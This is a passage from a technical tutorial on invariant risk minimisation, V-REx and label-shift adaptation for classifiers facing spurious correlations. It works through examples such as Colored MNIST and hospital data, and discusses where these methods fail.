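Here $R^e$ is the risk in environment e, and $w \circ \Phi$ means applying Φ first and then w. The sum rewards accuracy, as in ordinary training. The constraint means that someone who had only the data from one environment, and had to use Φ, could not find a better classifier than w. For squared error and log loss, the best classifier predicts the expected label, so the constraint amounts to

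$$\mathbb{E}^e[Y \mid \Phi(X) = h] \;\text{ is the same in every environment}$$

for each value h that occurs in all of them. In the two-signal example, a representation that keeps only A passes, since the best prediction is 80% or 20% in both environments. One that keeps B fails.

IRM requires less than invariant causal prediction, which a small regression example shows. Let

$$X_1 \sim N(0, \sigma^2), \qquad Y = X_1 + N(0, \sigma^2), \qquad X_2 = Y + N(0, 1)$$

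so that $X_1$ is a cause of Y and $X_2$ an effect, and let σ² be 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The table gives the regression coefficients.

| Inputs | σ² = 10 | σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ only | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Both | 0.09 for $X_1$, 0.91 for $X_2$ | 0.05 for $X_1$, 0.95 for $X_2$ |

The expected value of Y given $X_1$ is $X_1$ in both environments, so $X_1$ satisfies the IRM constraint. Given enough data, invariant causal prediction would reject $X_1$ because the residual variance rises from 10 to 20.

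### From the two-level problem to a gradient penalty

The IRM problem has two levels because each constraint contains its own minimisation. Solving these inner problems again after every small change to a large network would be impractical, so Arjovsky and colleagues derive a practical version, IRMv1, in three steps.

First, they replace the constraint with a penalty that grows as w gets further from optimal in an environment. The obvious choice, the squared distance between w and the best classifier for that environment, works poorly. Suppose the representation in the regression example consists of $X_1$ and $cX_2$, and w uses only the first. The solution one wants is $c = 0$, where the distance is zero. But when c is tiny, the best regression compensates with a huge coefficient on $cX_2$, which makes the distance huge. Training that changes c gradually would therefore never reach $c = 0$.

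Second, the method measures the gradient of the risk with respect to w. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so its squared length shows how far w is from optimal. This squared length also changes smoothly with c.

Third, they fix w. Halving the representation and doubling w leaves every prediction the same, but it changes the penalty, so training could shrink the penalty without making anything more invariant. Since any change in w can be absorbed into Φ, one can choose w in advance. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that for linear predictors it is enough to let w be the number 1. Φ then produces the prediction itself, and training minimises

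$$\sum_e \Big[\, R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\, \big\| \nabla_{w \mid w = 1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \,\Big]$$

$R^e(\Phi)$ is the ordinary training loss in environment e. The factor w multiplies the network's output and is fixed at 1. The gradient with respect to w shows whether the loss in this environment would fall if all outputs were scaled slightly up or down. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty for a nonzero gradient.

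With log loss, the output is the log-odds of Y = 1, so multiplying it by a number above 1 makes every prediction more confident. In the pooled data, the right confidence for a classifier that follows B is 81.5%. That is too low for the first environment, where B predicts the label correctly 86% of the time, and too high for the second, where it does so 77% of the time. The gradients with respect to the multiplier therefore have opposite signs in the two environments, so they cancel in the pooled data but add up when squared.

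Squared error makes the sums easier. Code Y, A and B as −1 or 1. For a predictor f, the gradient is then

$$2\,\mathbb{E}^e[f(X)\,(f(X) - Y)]$$

If f is 0.63B, the best multiple of B for the pooled data, the gradient is −0.11 in the first environment and 0.11 in the second. If f is 0.6A, the gradient is zero in both. Among weighted sums aA + bB, only 0.6A and the constant 0 have no penalty, and 0.6A has the lower loss, so it is the ideal solution.

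This requires a large λ. Ordinary training gives roughly 0.42A + 0.47B, whose predicted labels follow B. Its summed loss is 0.38 lower than that of 0.6A, and its squared gradients sum to only 0.0035, so 0.6A achieves a lower objective only if λ is above about 109. At λ = 1,000, the best weights are about 0.61 for A and 0.12 for B, so the predicted labels follow A but the scores still depend partly on B. The sample code from Arjovsky and colleagues uses a ratio equivalent to λ = 100,000.

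A gradient estimated from a minibatch is noisy, and squaring it turns the noise into a positive penalty even when the true gradient is zero. Multiplying gradient estimates from two separate minibatches of the same environment avoids this problem, because their independent errors average out in the product.

Arjovsky and colleagues compared IRM with ordinary training and invariant causal prediction in simulations based on the regression example, with $X_1$ and $X_2$ each replaced by ten variables. They tried eight versions, some with a hidden confounder and some in which the inputs were mixtures of the original variables. IRM estimated the weights most accurately across these versions. Invariant causal prediction tended to reject most inputs as causes, so it gave too little weight to the real causes.

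### Colored MNIST

The best-known test of IRM is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues made from a standard collection of handwritten digits. They built it as follows:

1. Give each image a provisional label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip this label with probability 25%. The result is the final label Y.
3. Set a colour variable equal to Y, then flip it with probability 20% in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment.
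4. Colour the digit red or green accordingly.

The digit is signal A and matches Y 75% of the time in every environment. The colour is the confounder, and it matches Y in 80% of the images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of the test images. The label noise in step 2 is essential because without it a network could classify perfectly from the digit, and colour would not improve its accuracy.

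The table gives the mean accuracy over ten runs.

| Model | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

A classifier that used only colour would score 85% in training and 10% in the test, so the ordinary network relied mostly on colour. Its extra 2.4 points in training presumably come from memorising noisy labels. IRM recovered most of the greyscale network's accuracy without anyone identifying colour as the problem. However, its results varied more from run to run, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points in the test, compared with 0.4 for the greyscale network.

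Arjovsky and colleagues also plotted the share of images with Y = 1 at each value of the network's output. The curves differed clearly between environments under ordinary training but were much closer under IRM, except at extreme outputs, where there were few images from which to estimate the difference.

Small changes to the task can undo this success. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) reports that IRM did no better than ordinary training on another set of coloured digits, and *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) shows that IRMv1 fails when colour, rather than the digit, is the invariant signal.

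### Equalising the risks

In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020), the penalty is on differences in the loss itself. The simpler version of the method, V-REx, minimises

$$\sum_e R^e(f) + \beta\, \text{Var}\big(R^1(f), \dots, R^m(f)\big)$$

where m is the number of environments. With β = 0 this is ordinary training, and a very large β forces the risks to be equal. In the two-signal example, following B gives error rates of 14% and 23%, while following A gives 20% in both, so a strong penalty favours A.

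Group DRO, which trains on the worst environment, would also choose A here, because A's worst error rate is 20% and B's is 23%. But if C agreed with Y in 95% and 90% of cases, B's error rates would be 9.5% and 14%, and B would have the better worst case. V-REx could still reject B because its two error rates differ, though it may have to raise the loss in the easier environment to do so. Doing so makes sense if one expects future environments to differ by more than the training environments do.

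On Colored MNIST, V-REx reached 68.7% accuracy in the test environment, about the same as IRM, while minimising the loss in the worst environment gave 22.3%. These figures overstate how well the successful methods work, because *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* notes that some results in its comparison came from tuning on the test set. In a second comparison on Colored MNIST, with settings chosen using only the training environments, ordinary training, IRM and V-REx all scored about 52%.

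Equal risk and an unchanged $P(Y \mid \Phi)$ are different conditions, and either can hold without the other. The regression example shows how badly V-REx can go wrong when some environments are noisier than others. The predictor $aX_1 + bX_2$ has the squared error

$$\sigma^2\left[(1 - a - b)^2 + (1 - b)^2\right] + b^2$$

This is the same for σ² = 10 and σ² = 20 only if the bracket is zero, which requires a = 0 and b = 1. A strong V-REx penalty therefore selects $X_2$, the effect of Y, whose error is 1 in both environments. The cause $X_1$ has errors of 10 and 20, so V-REx penalises it. IRMv1 instead selects $X_1$ and penalises $X_2$, because only $X_1$ and the constant 0 have zero gradients in both environments. If the way Y affects $X_2$ changes in a later environment, the V-REx predictor fails but the IRM predictor does not. In line with this, V-REx did poorly in simulations where the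 noise in Y varied between environments.

V-REx has an advantage over IRM when the environments also differ in which inputs are common. If $P(X)$ changes but $P(Y \mid X)$ does not, the complete input already satisfies the IRM constraint, so IRM offers no protection beyond ordinary training. V-REx still pushes the network to improve where its loss is high. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reports that V-REx did better than IRM on three versions of Colored MNIST whose training environments also differ in their mix of classes, digits or shades.

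The comparison included 340 random combinations of settings at each level of imbalance, to check whether IRM's poor results came from a bad choice of settings. Under strong imbalance, IRM did not beat guessing with any combination. V-REx beat guessing with 4.4% of the combinations for classes, 23.7% for digits and 2.0% for shades, but someone who could not check the results on the test environment would be unlikely to pick one of these.

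### Invariance given the label

For anti-causal tasks, the causal graph led instead to the condition that predictions should be independent of C given Y. Without records of C, one can require the representation to have the same distribution given Y in every environment. This fixes $P(\Phi \mid Y)$, whereas IRM fixes $P(Y \mid \Phi)$. If $P(Y)$ is the same in every environment, fixing $P(\Phi \mid Y)$ also fixes $P(Y \mid \Phi)$, by Bayes' rule. Arjovsky and colleagues note that a method based on $P(\Phi \mid Y)$ could in principle solve Colored MNIST as well as IRM does, since $P(Y)$ and the mix of digits are the same in all its environments.

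The two conditions are no longer equivalent when the environments differ in more than the link between C and Y. The table shows the effect on signal A.

| What changes between the environments | $P(Y = 1 \mid A = 1)$ | $P(A = 1 \mid Y = 1)$ | Error when following A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the agreement between C and Y | 80% in both | 80% in both | 20% in both |
| A is an effect of Y, and $P(Y = 1)$ rises from 50% to 80% | 80%, then 94% | 80% in both | 20% in both |
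| A is a cause of Y, and $P(A = 1)$ rises from 50% to 80% | 80% in both | 80%, then 94% | 20% in both |

IRM would wrongly reject A in the second row, which is the ordinary situation of two hospitals with different rates of a disease. The condition on $P(\Phi \mid Y)$ would wrongly reject A in the third row. V-REx would keep A in every row because A's error rate stays the same, but the rate stays the same only because A is wrong equally often for both labels.

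Some methods for adapting to a new site impose a cruder condition and give Φ the same overall distribution in both environments, regardless of Y. This forces the classifier to predict each label equally often in both. If half the patients at the first site are ill and the classifier is right about all of them, it must call half the patients ill at the second site too. If 90% of them really are, it can be right about at most 60%. (Arjovsky and colleagues put the limit at 20% in the same example, which appears to be a slip.)

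A feature can also have the same relation with the label in every environment without being independent of C given Y. In the invented review task, the two periods can serve as environments. In both periods, readers find 70% of detailed reviews helpful, and 70% of helpful reviews are detailed. Detail therefore satisfies the IRM condition and the condition on $P(\Phi \mid Y)$, even though it is not independent of sentiment given the label. Sentiment satisfies neither condition, because its link with the votes reverses between the periods.

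## What invariant risk minimisation assumes and where it fails

Arjovsky and colleagues prove that IRM finds a stable predictor for linear models if the number of environments grows with the number of parameters in the representation, but they could not prove a similar result for non-linear models. Two environments were often enough in their experiments, so the theorem may require more environments than necessary. But later work has identified several situations in which IRM fails even with unlimited data.

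### When the base rate moves

As noted earlier, the IRM constraint can rule out a stable symptom of Y when the base rate, $P(Y)$, differs between environments. Suppose signal A matches Y 80% of the time at two hospitals, but half the patients are ill at the first and only 20% at the second. At the second hospital,

$$P(Y = 1 \mid A = 1) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8} = 0.5$$

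At the first hospital this probability is 0.8, so the constraint rules out A. It even rules out a constant prediction, because the best constant is 50% at one hospital and 20% at the other. There may be no representation that satisfies the constraint.

The practical version, IRMv1, keeps A in this example, but only by luck. With A and Y coded as −1 or 1, its penalty on the prediction 0.6A depends only on how often A matches Y, which is 80% at both hospitals. If A were instead 1 in 90% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones, it would match Y 80% of the time at the first hospital and 74% at the second, and 0.6A would incur a penalty.

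A change in the base rate can be recognised in the data because it shifts the log-odds of Y = 1 by the same amount at every value of the feature. Here they fall by 1.39 both when A = 1 (from 1.39 to 0) and when A = 0 (from −1.39 to −2.77). When a feature's association with the label weakens instead, the log-odds at its different values move closer together.

One repair is to weight the cases so that $P(Y)$ is the same in every environment before applying IRM. Balancing the labels at the second hospital restores the 80% but reduces the effective sample size to 64% of the original. However, balancing does harm if A causes Y. Suppose the share of cases with A = 1 rises from 50% in the first environment to 80% in the second, which raises $P(Y = 1)$ to 68%. The probability of Y = 1 given A = 1 is 80% in both environments, and balancing the labels would lower it to 65% in the second. One therefore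 needs the causal graph to decide whether to balance.

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem with an unrecorded cause of Y. If that cause becomes more common, its effect on Y may stay the same, but what its traces in the inputs indicate changes. For example, if one group of people uses a word more than others do, someone who uses it is more likely to belong to that group when the group is larger. IRM can then succeed only if the inputs also contain information that doesn't depend on how common the cause is.

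### How many environments are enough

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, give an exact count for a simple model. The data contain stable features, which have the same distribution given Y everywhere, and $d_e$ unstable features, whose averages given Y differ between environments. All features are normally distributed, $P(Y)$ is fixed and the data are unlimited. For linear representations, the result depends on the number of environments E:

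- If $E > d_e$, then under mild conditions every non-constant predictor that satisfies the IRM constraint uses only stable features.
- If $E \le d_e$ and the averages are linearly independent across environments, some predictor satisfies the constraint, uses unstable features and has a lower risk than the best stable predictor. IRM therefore prefers it.

An example with two unstable features shows how this happens. IRM trains on hospitals 1 and 2, and hospital 3 is new. Each feature has variance 1 given Y, and its mean when Y = 0 is the negative of its mean when Y = 1. The labels are balanced.

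| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the first unstable feature when Y = 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Average of the second when Y = 1 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Average of their sum when Y = 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Accuracy using a stable feature | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy using the sum | 86% | 86% | 14% |
| Accuracy using both | 91% | 91% | 38% |

Neither unstable feature satisfies the constraint alone, but their sum has the same relation to Y at both training hospitals. The predictor that uses the stable feature and the sum also satisfies the constraint, but its accuracy at hospital 3 is worse than guessing. With a third training hospital, this predictor would violate the constraint unless the two averages there also added up to 1.5.

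Each further environment removes one such combination, so a task with several hundred unstable features would need several hundred environments. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) reports that, with fewer environments than spurious correlations, the IRMv1 penalty can be close to zero even when the predictor is not invariant. A better check than the size of the penalty is to leave out each environment in turn, train on the others and test on the one left out.

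*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* gives a more encouraging result for inputs with finitely many possible values. It assumes that the joint distribution is an analytic function of whatever varies between environments, which roughly means that the function's behaviour over any small range determines its behaviour everywhere. Under this assumption, almost any two distinct environments are enough to identify every predictor that satisfies the full IRM constraint in all environments. A shift in $P(C, Y)$ with fixed $P(X \mid C, Y)$ meets the assumption because the joint distribution is linear in the group shares.

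This is consistent with the count above because finitely many inputs can be grouped into a representation in only finitely many ways, so a false match between two environments would be a coincidence. With continuous features, one can produce such a match by adjusting the weights. Images have so many possible values that they are presumably closer to the continuous case.

The environments also have to differ in the strength of the shortcut. Grunenwald and colleagues varied the size of this difference between two training environments. With no difference, IRM was no better than ordinary training. Its accuracy on shifted data tended to rise as the difference grew, although even a small one helped. They also cite a 2021 study by Dranker and colleagues, who found little benefit from IRM when the environments were the natural genres of MultiNLI, a sentence-pair dataset. IRM did better when the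 researchers built environments that differed in how common a known bias was. But someone who knows the bias well enough to do that could often record it and use the methods that need C.

### Inputs unlike the training data

For non-linear representations, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that looks invariant in training but fails elsewhere. It uses only the stable features for inputs near the centre of a training environment, and all the features for other inputs. With 100 unstable features, one can choose these central regions so that at most one training input in about 270,000 falls outside them, which makes the IRM penalty tiny. In an environment far from all the training environments, almost every input falls outside these regions, so the predictor behaves like one from ordinary training. If the unstable features reverse strongly enough, it can be wrong on about 97% of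 cases.

The theorem shows that such a predictor exists, but it doesn't show that training would find it. The result also depends on new inputs that look unlike any training inputs. When only $P(C, Y)$ shifts, new cases come from the same groups as before, so the predictor mostly uses stable features on them. The result is more worrying for a hospital with a new type of scanner, where $P(X \mid C, Y)$ changes as well.

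A classifier can also fail on new inputs when a stable feature determines the label completely. Suppose $X_1$ is 1 when $Y = 1$ and −1 otherwise, and an unstable feature $X_2$ is also 1 or −1. The sign of $X_1 + 0.5X_2$ then always predicts $Y$ correctly, whatever the association between $X_2$ and $Y$. Comparing environments gives no reason to drop $X_2$, because $X_2$ adds no information about $Y$ once $X_1$ is known. If $X_2$ later takes the value −3 in a case with $X_1 = 1$, the prediction is wrong.

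In 2021, Ahuja and colleagues proposed fixing this by combining the invariance constraint with an information bottleneck, a penalty on the amount of information in the representation. In the example, $X_1$ takes two equally likely values, so it contains 1 bit. The sum takes four values and contains about 1.47 bits if $X_2$ matches Y 90% of the time. Both predict the label perfectly in training, so the bottleneck favours $X_1$. Grunenwald and colleagues cite this work as one of the few to provide guarantees for IRM in classification, under more specific assumptions than the original theory.

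### When violations cancel in the penalty

IRMv1 can also fail when the training environments are sufficient for the full IRM constraint to work. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* shows this with two signals that are independent given Y. Signal A matches Y 90% of the time in every environment, while B matches it 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. The table compares predictions of the form $aA + bB$, with all variables coded as −1 or 1. The loss is half the squared error, and the last column gives results for a test environment where B matches Y only 10% of the time.

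| Training | Weight on A | Weight on B | Loss at 80% | Loss at 75% | Loss at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (ERM) | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with an unlimited penalty | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

IRMv1 gives the unstable signal more weight than ordinary training does. To see why, let r be the average of B times Y, which is 0.6 in the first environment and 0.5 in the second. The penalty is zero when

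$$a^2 + b^2 + 1.6\,abr = 0.8\,a + br$$

This holds for every r if $1.6ab = b$ and $a^2 + b^2 = 0.8a$. One solution is a = 0.8 and b = 0, which is the predictor we want, but a = 0.625 and b = 0.33 also works. Neither equation contains r, so adding more environments of the same kind does not remove this second solution. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) notes that IRMv1 selects such extra solutions whenever their training loss is lower. Here, the second solution has the lower loss if B matches Y more than about 71% of the time on average.

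The full IRM constraint compares predictions with labels separately at each value of the output. IRMv1 only tests whether scaling all the outputs together would reduce the loss, so errors at different outputs can cancel. In the first environment, the IRMv1 predictor is slightly overconfident when A and B agree and underconfident when they disagree. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) attributes the failure to the same simplification. If the classifier on top of the representation can only rescale it, the constraint reduces to a condition on averages that vary between environments.

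The same algebra shows that the extra solution exists only if A matches Y more than about 85% of the time. It does not occur in the earlier two-signal example, where the figure is 80%, or in Colored MNIST, where it is 75%. Success on those tasks is therefore weak evidence about tasks with a more reliable signal. When the extra solution does occur, it damages the predicted probabilities, but a is always larger than b, so the predicted labels still follow A and are right 90% of the time.

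The paper also reports training neural networks on coloured digits, using 100 random combinations of settings. On the original Colored MNIST, IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss than ordinary training. With the agreement rates in the table above, the two methods did about equally well. This is a milder failure than the theory predicts, perhaps because real training does not reach the exact minimum.

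One can detect the problem by grouping held-out cases by the classifier's output and comparing the share with Y = 1 across environments. When A is 1 and B is −1, the IRMv1 predictor's output corresponds to a probability of 65%, but the true shares are 69% and 75%. Adding the V-REx penalty would also rule out this predictor, because its losses differ between the two training environments, while those of 0.8A are equal.

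### When some environments are noisier

Adding V-REx helps only if the stable predictor has the same loss in every environment, which it did not in the earlier regression example. In a variant of that example, $X_1$ has a variance of 10 in both environments, Y is $X_1$ plus noise, and $X_2$ is Y plus further noise. The noise in $X_2$ has a variance of 1 in the first environment and 4 in the second, so $X_2$ is unstable. The table shows the weighted sum of $X_1$ and $X_2$ that each method selects under a strong penalty, and its squared error in each environment.

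| Variance of the noise in Y | IRM | V-REx |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in both | $X_1$, errors 1 and 1 | $X_1$, errors 1 and 1 |
| 2 in the first, 1 in the second | $X_1$, errors 2 and 1 | $0.63X_1 + 0.37X_2$, errors 0.94 and 0.94 |

The two methods agree when the noise is equal, but when it is unequal, V-REx uses $X_2$ to reduce the larger error to the level of the smaller one. If the variance of the noise in $X_2$ later rises to 16 and the variance of the noise in $Y$ is 1, the V-REx predictor has an error of 2.5 and the IRM predictor has an error of 1.

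*From Objectives to What Models Learn* (Wang, He and Cui, 2026) derives a general condition under which the V-REx penalty rewards using a feature. The condition is that the feature is more strongly associated with the label in environments where the loss without it is higher. Giving the feature a small weight then makes the losses more equal across environments. This effect disappears when the loss without the feature is the same in every environment.

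IRM can make the opposite mistake. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* gives an example with two predictors that both satisfy the full IRM constraint in every environment. The first always has a loss of 0.47. The second has a loss of 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ varies between −1/6 and 1/3. If θ is negative in all the training environments, IRM chooses the second, whose loss can later rise to 0.50. A penalty on differences in loss would favour the first. The difference is small in this example, but it shows that we can have the correct set of invariant predictors and still not know which is safest.

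Choosing between the methods therefore requires some idea of how noisy the labels are. For example, if two doctors label the same sample of cases at each hospital and disagree much more often at one hospital than at another, equal losses are probably the wrong goal.

### Limited data and large networks

In a finite sample, the association between a stable feature and the label differs slightly between environments by chance. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* gives an example with three environments in which A fails to match Y 25% of the time. The paper changes these rates to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, and makes similar changes for B. Differences of half a percentage point are typical with about 7,500 cases per environment. After these changes, the only solution left under a strict version of the IRMv1 constraint was to predict zero for every case.

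A moderate penalty tolerates such differences but can leave the classifier partly dependent on the confounder, as in the earlier calculations with λ = 1,000. The penalty's strength should therefore increase with the amount of data, but there is no established rule for choosing it.

Large networks have a different problem because they can fit every training example. With squared error, a perfect fit means f(X) = Y, so the quantity that IRMv1 penalises, the average of f(X)(f(X) − Y), is zero in every environment. The V-REx penalty is also zero because all the losses are zero. Both penalties are zero even if the network fitted most examples by their background and memorised the rest. With log loss, both penalties approach zero as the network becomes more confident.

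Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, prove the stronger result that, even in a very simple setting, a method that fits all the training data with any positive margin cannot produce a classifier with the required invariance. Optimising the penalty better therefore does not solve the problem. They propose an algorithm for the same setting that is designed not to fit all the data, and prove that the classifier it learns is invariant. They test their theory on simulated data and on Waterbirds.

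The warning sign is a training loss close to zero. A user can then recalculate the penalty on held-out cases from the same environments, where memorised labels do not help. The simplest things to try are early stopping and strong regularisation, which group DRO also needs. Another option is to train only a small part of the network.

### How a shortcut fades as the penalty grows

Wang and colleagues study how a shortcut changes as the penalty gets stronger. They use the mathematics of Landau theory, which physicists use to describe how a magnet loses its magnetisation when heated. The approach works because a shortcut has a small weight when it has almost disappeared, so only the lowest powers of that weight matter.

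Their simplest model has one feature whose total weight β is the product of two parameters, w and θ, as in a network with two layers. Penalties fall into two main classes. A quadratic penalty contains terms such as w², while a quartic penalty starts with terms such as w²θ². If their strengths are $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_4$, the weight after training is

$$|\beta| = \frac{\max\left(0,\; |a| - \sqrt{\mu(\mu + \lambda_2 \gamma)}\right)}{m + \lambda_4 \gamma}$$

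Here, a is the association between the feature and the label, m is the curvature of the ordinary loss, μ is the strength of an L2 penalty, and γ measures how much the feature varies between environments. The table uses values from one of their simulations (a = 0.5, m = 2.25, μ = 0.2 and γ = 1).

| Strength of the penalty | Weight with a quadratic penalty | Weight with a quartic penalty |
|---|---|---|
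| 0 | 0.133 | 0.133 |
| 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.109 |
| 1.05 | 0 | 0.091 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.024 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.003 |

A quadratic penalty removes the feature completely at a finite strength, whereas a quartic one only shrinks its weight. The IRMv1 penalty is quartic because its lowest-order term is β² = w²θ². The V-REx penalty is also quartic when the losses without the feature are equal across environments. This explains why IRM can leave traces of a shortcut even under a strong penalty.

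IRMv1 also has higher-order terms, one of which is negative, so the shortcut's weight may not fall steadily as the penalty grows and can drop suddenly when the penalty is large. Simulations with two-layer linear models and small non-linear networks broadly confirmed these patterns. Stable features also lost weight earlier with 256 examples per environment than with 8,192. The formula is exact only for the simplest model, and for other models it holds only while the shortcut's weight is small.

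One quadratic penalty makes the average representation equal across environments. It can remove a shortcut completely, but it may also remove useful features if the environments have different base rates. One therefore has to check that a penalty targets the right differences before choosing it for how well it removes shortcuts.

### IRM on text shortcuts

Grunenwald and colleagues tested IRMv1 on text under fairly favourable conditions. They kept a pretrained language model fixed and trained only a linear classifier on the 768 numbers it produced for each text. With around 70,000 or more training examples per task, such a classifier can't easily memorise its data. The label proportions were the same in every environment.

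The three experiments created shortcuts in different ways. In the first, the label determined which of several neutral words, such as "moon" or "sun", was inserted throughout the text. In the second, an unrecorded variable influenced both the label and the inserted feature. In the third, texts were selected so that an existing feature was associated with the label. Each shortcut differed in strength between two training environments and reversed at test time. The table gives accuracy on the reversed data, with ordinary training first and IRM second.

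| Source of the shortcut | Helpfulness of book reviews | News topics | Film genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 12%, 67% | 42%, 80% | 15%, 73% |
| Unrecorded common cause | 50%, 64% | 24%, 70% | 62%, 69% |
| Selection | 54%, 72% | 76%, 84% | 21%, 70% |

IRM did better in all nine cases, but it was 2 to 12 percentage points less accurate on data that resembled the training data. The first two tasks are causal and the third is anti-causal, so IRM can work in either direction when the base rate is fixed.

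These figures probably overstate what a user could expect, because the researchers chose the penalty strength using accuracy on reversed data, which a user would not have. The results for the common cause also look less secure than the others. In the runs used to choose the penalty, ordinary training was more accurate than every version of IRM on that kind of shortcut, for all three datasets and all four levels of label noise.

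One test used real biographies, in which the shortcut, gender, was already present. The task was to tell two professions apart, one typical of men and one of women. The researchers chose biographies so that gender matched the typical profession in 99% of cases in one environment and 80% in the other, then reversed the association. Over ten pairs of professions, average accuracy was 43% for ordinary training and 79% for IRM. For the hardest pair, attorneys and paralegals, IRM raised accuracy from 8% to 47%, still slightly below guessing.

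The last experiment added actors' names to film reviews, with Morgan Freeman usually in positive reviews and Adam Sandler in negative ones. The language model may already have learned other associations with these names during its training. With λ = 100, accuracy varied by only 5.5 points depending on whether the name was absent, matched the review or contradicted it, compared with 29.6 points for ordinary training. But average accuracy on the test reviews fell from 73.9% to 70.4%. With λ = 10, average accuracy was 74.5%, but misleading names lowered accuracy by 14.6 points, compared with 18.6 for ordinary training and 4.9 with λ = 100.

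## Adapting to the new distribution instead of ignoring the confounder

Most of the methods so far try to stop predictions from depending on C. But C is useful evidence if we know how it relates to Y where the classifier is used. A doctor interpreting a positive test considers how common the disease is among similar patients. Sun and colleagues argue that a classifier can do the same if it uses the link between C and Y at the new hospital instead of the one in its training data.

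### A known target

Sometimes the new $P(C, Y)$ is available, for example from public health statistics. One can then weight each training example by

$$w(c, y) = \frac{P_t(c, y)}{P_s(c, y)}$$

where s stands for the training data (the source) and t for the place of use (the target). If $P(X \mid C, Y)$ is the same in both, training on the weighted data gives the best classifier for the target. Balancing is the special case in which the target is an imaginary population where C and Y are unrelated.

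Chaibub Neto and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects a third of the population and is twice as common in men as in women. If half the population is male, 4/9 of men and 2/9 of women have the disease. The training set has 10,000 people, and its link between sex and disease is stronger than in the population. The table uses invented training counts to show three ways of matching the population.

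| Group | Training examples | Share in the target | Weight | Undersampling | Oversampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men with the disease | 4,000 | 22.2% | 0.56 | 800 | 4,000 |
| Men without it | 1,000 | 27.8% | 2.78 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Women with the disease | 1,000 | 11.1% | 1.11 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Women without it | 4,000 | 38.9% | 0.97 | 1,400 | 7,000 |

Undersampling keeps only 3,600 people because healthy men are scarce. Oversampling keeps everyone but uses each healthy man five times, which adds no information about healthy men. Weighting gives an effective sample size of about 7,200. All three methods require retraining for every new site.

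### Estimating the target from unlabelled cases

Usually nobody knows the new $P(C, Y)$, since finding out Y is the classifier's job. Sun and colleagues' method, test-time label-shift adaptation (TTLSA), estimates it from the new inputs alone. It treats the pair (C, Y) as one label, which has four values if both variables are binary. If $P(X \mid C, Y)$ is fixed, a shift in $P(C, Y)$ is an ordinary label shift in this larger label, so existing corrections for label shift apply. The steps are:

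1. Train a classifier on the source data to give $p_s(c, y \mid x)$, the probability of each group. This requires records of C.
2. Calibrate these probabilities on held-out source data, so that cases given a probability of 70% belong to the group about 70% of the time.
3. Count how common each group is in the source data, which gives $p_s(c, y)$.
4. Estimate the new shares $p_t(c, y)$ from unlabelled target inputs.
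5. Rescale the probabilities for each new case and add them up over C.

Step 5 uses Bayes' rule:

$$p_t(c, y \mid x) \propto p_s(c, y \mid x)\, \frac{p_t(c, y)}{p_s(c, y)}, \qquad p_t(y \mid x) = \sum_c p_t(c, y \mid x)$$

Dividing a group's predicted probability by the group's old share gives a quantity proportional to $p(x \mid c, y)$, which is the same in both distributions. The method therefore doesn't need to model how scans or texts are generated.

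Step 4 uses expectation-maximisation (EM), an algorithm that alternates between guessing the unknown groups and updating the estimated shares. Let π be the current estimate, starting from the source shares, and let there be N new cases. One round consists of

$$q_n(c, y) = \frac{p_s(c, y \mid x_n)\, \pi(c, y) / p_s(c, y)}{\sum_{c', y'} p_s(c', y' \mid x_n)\, \pi(c', y') / p_s(c', y')}$$

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(c, y) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} q_n(c, y)$$

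The first formula calculates each case's group probabilities as if the current estimate were right. The second replaces the estimate with the average of those probabilities over all the new cases. Repeating the two steps increases the likelihood of the new inputs until it reaches its maximum. The log-likelihood is concave in π, so the algorithm can't get stuck at a lower local peak, and the maximum is unique as long as the inputs contain enough information to tell the groups apart. If there are many groups, Sun and colleagues suggest adding a few imaginary cases to each to keep the estimates for rare groups stable.

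Saerens and colleagues proposed this use of EM for ordinary label shift in 2002. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (Tasche, 2026) extends the method to more general kinds of label and studies shifts that combine label shift with covariate shift.

### Adapting in the two-signal example

Take the two-signal example again (A matches Y 80% of the time, B matches C 95%), and suppose that C agrees with Y in 90% of the training data but only 10% of cases at the new site. Nobody at the new site knows C or Y, but anyone can count how often A and B agree. This happens in 72% of the training cases and only 28% of the new ones. If r is the agreement between C and Y, A and B agree in a fraction

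$$0.23 + 0.54\, r$$

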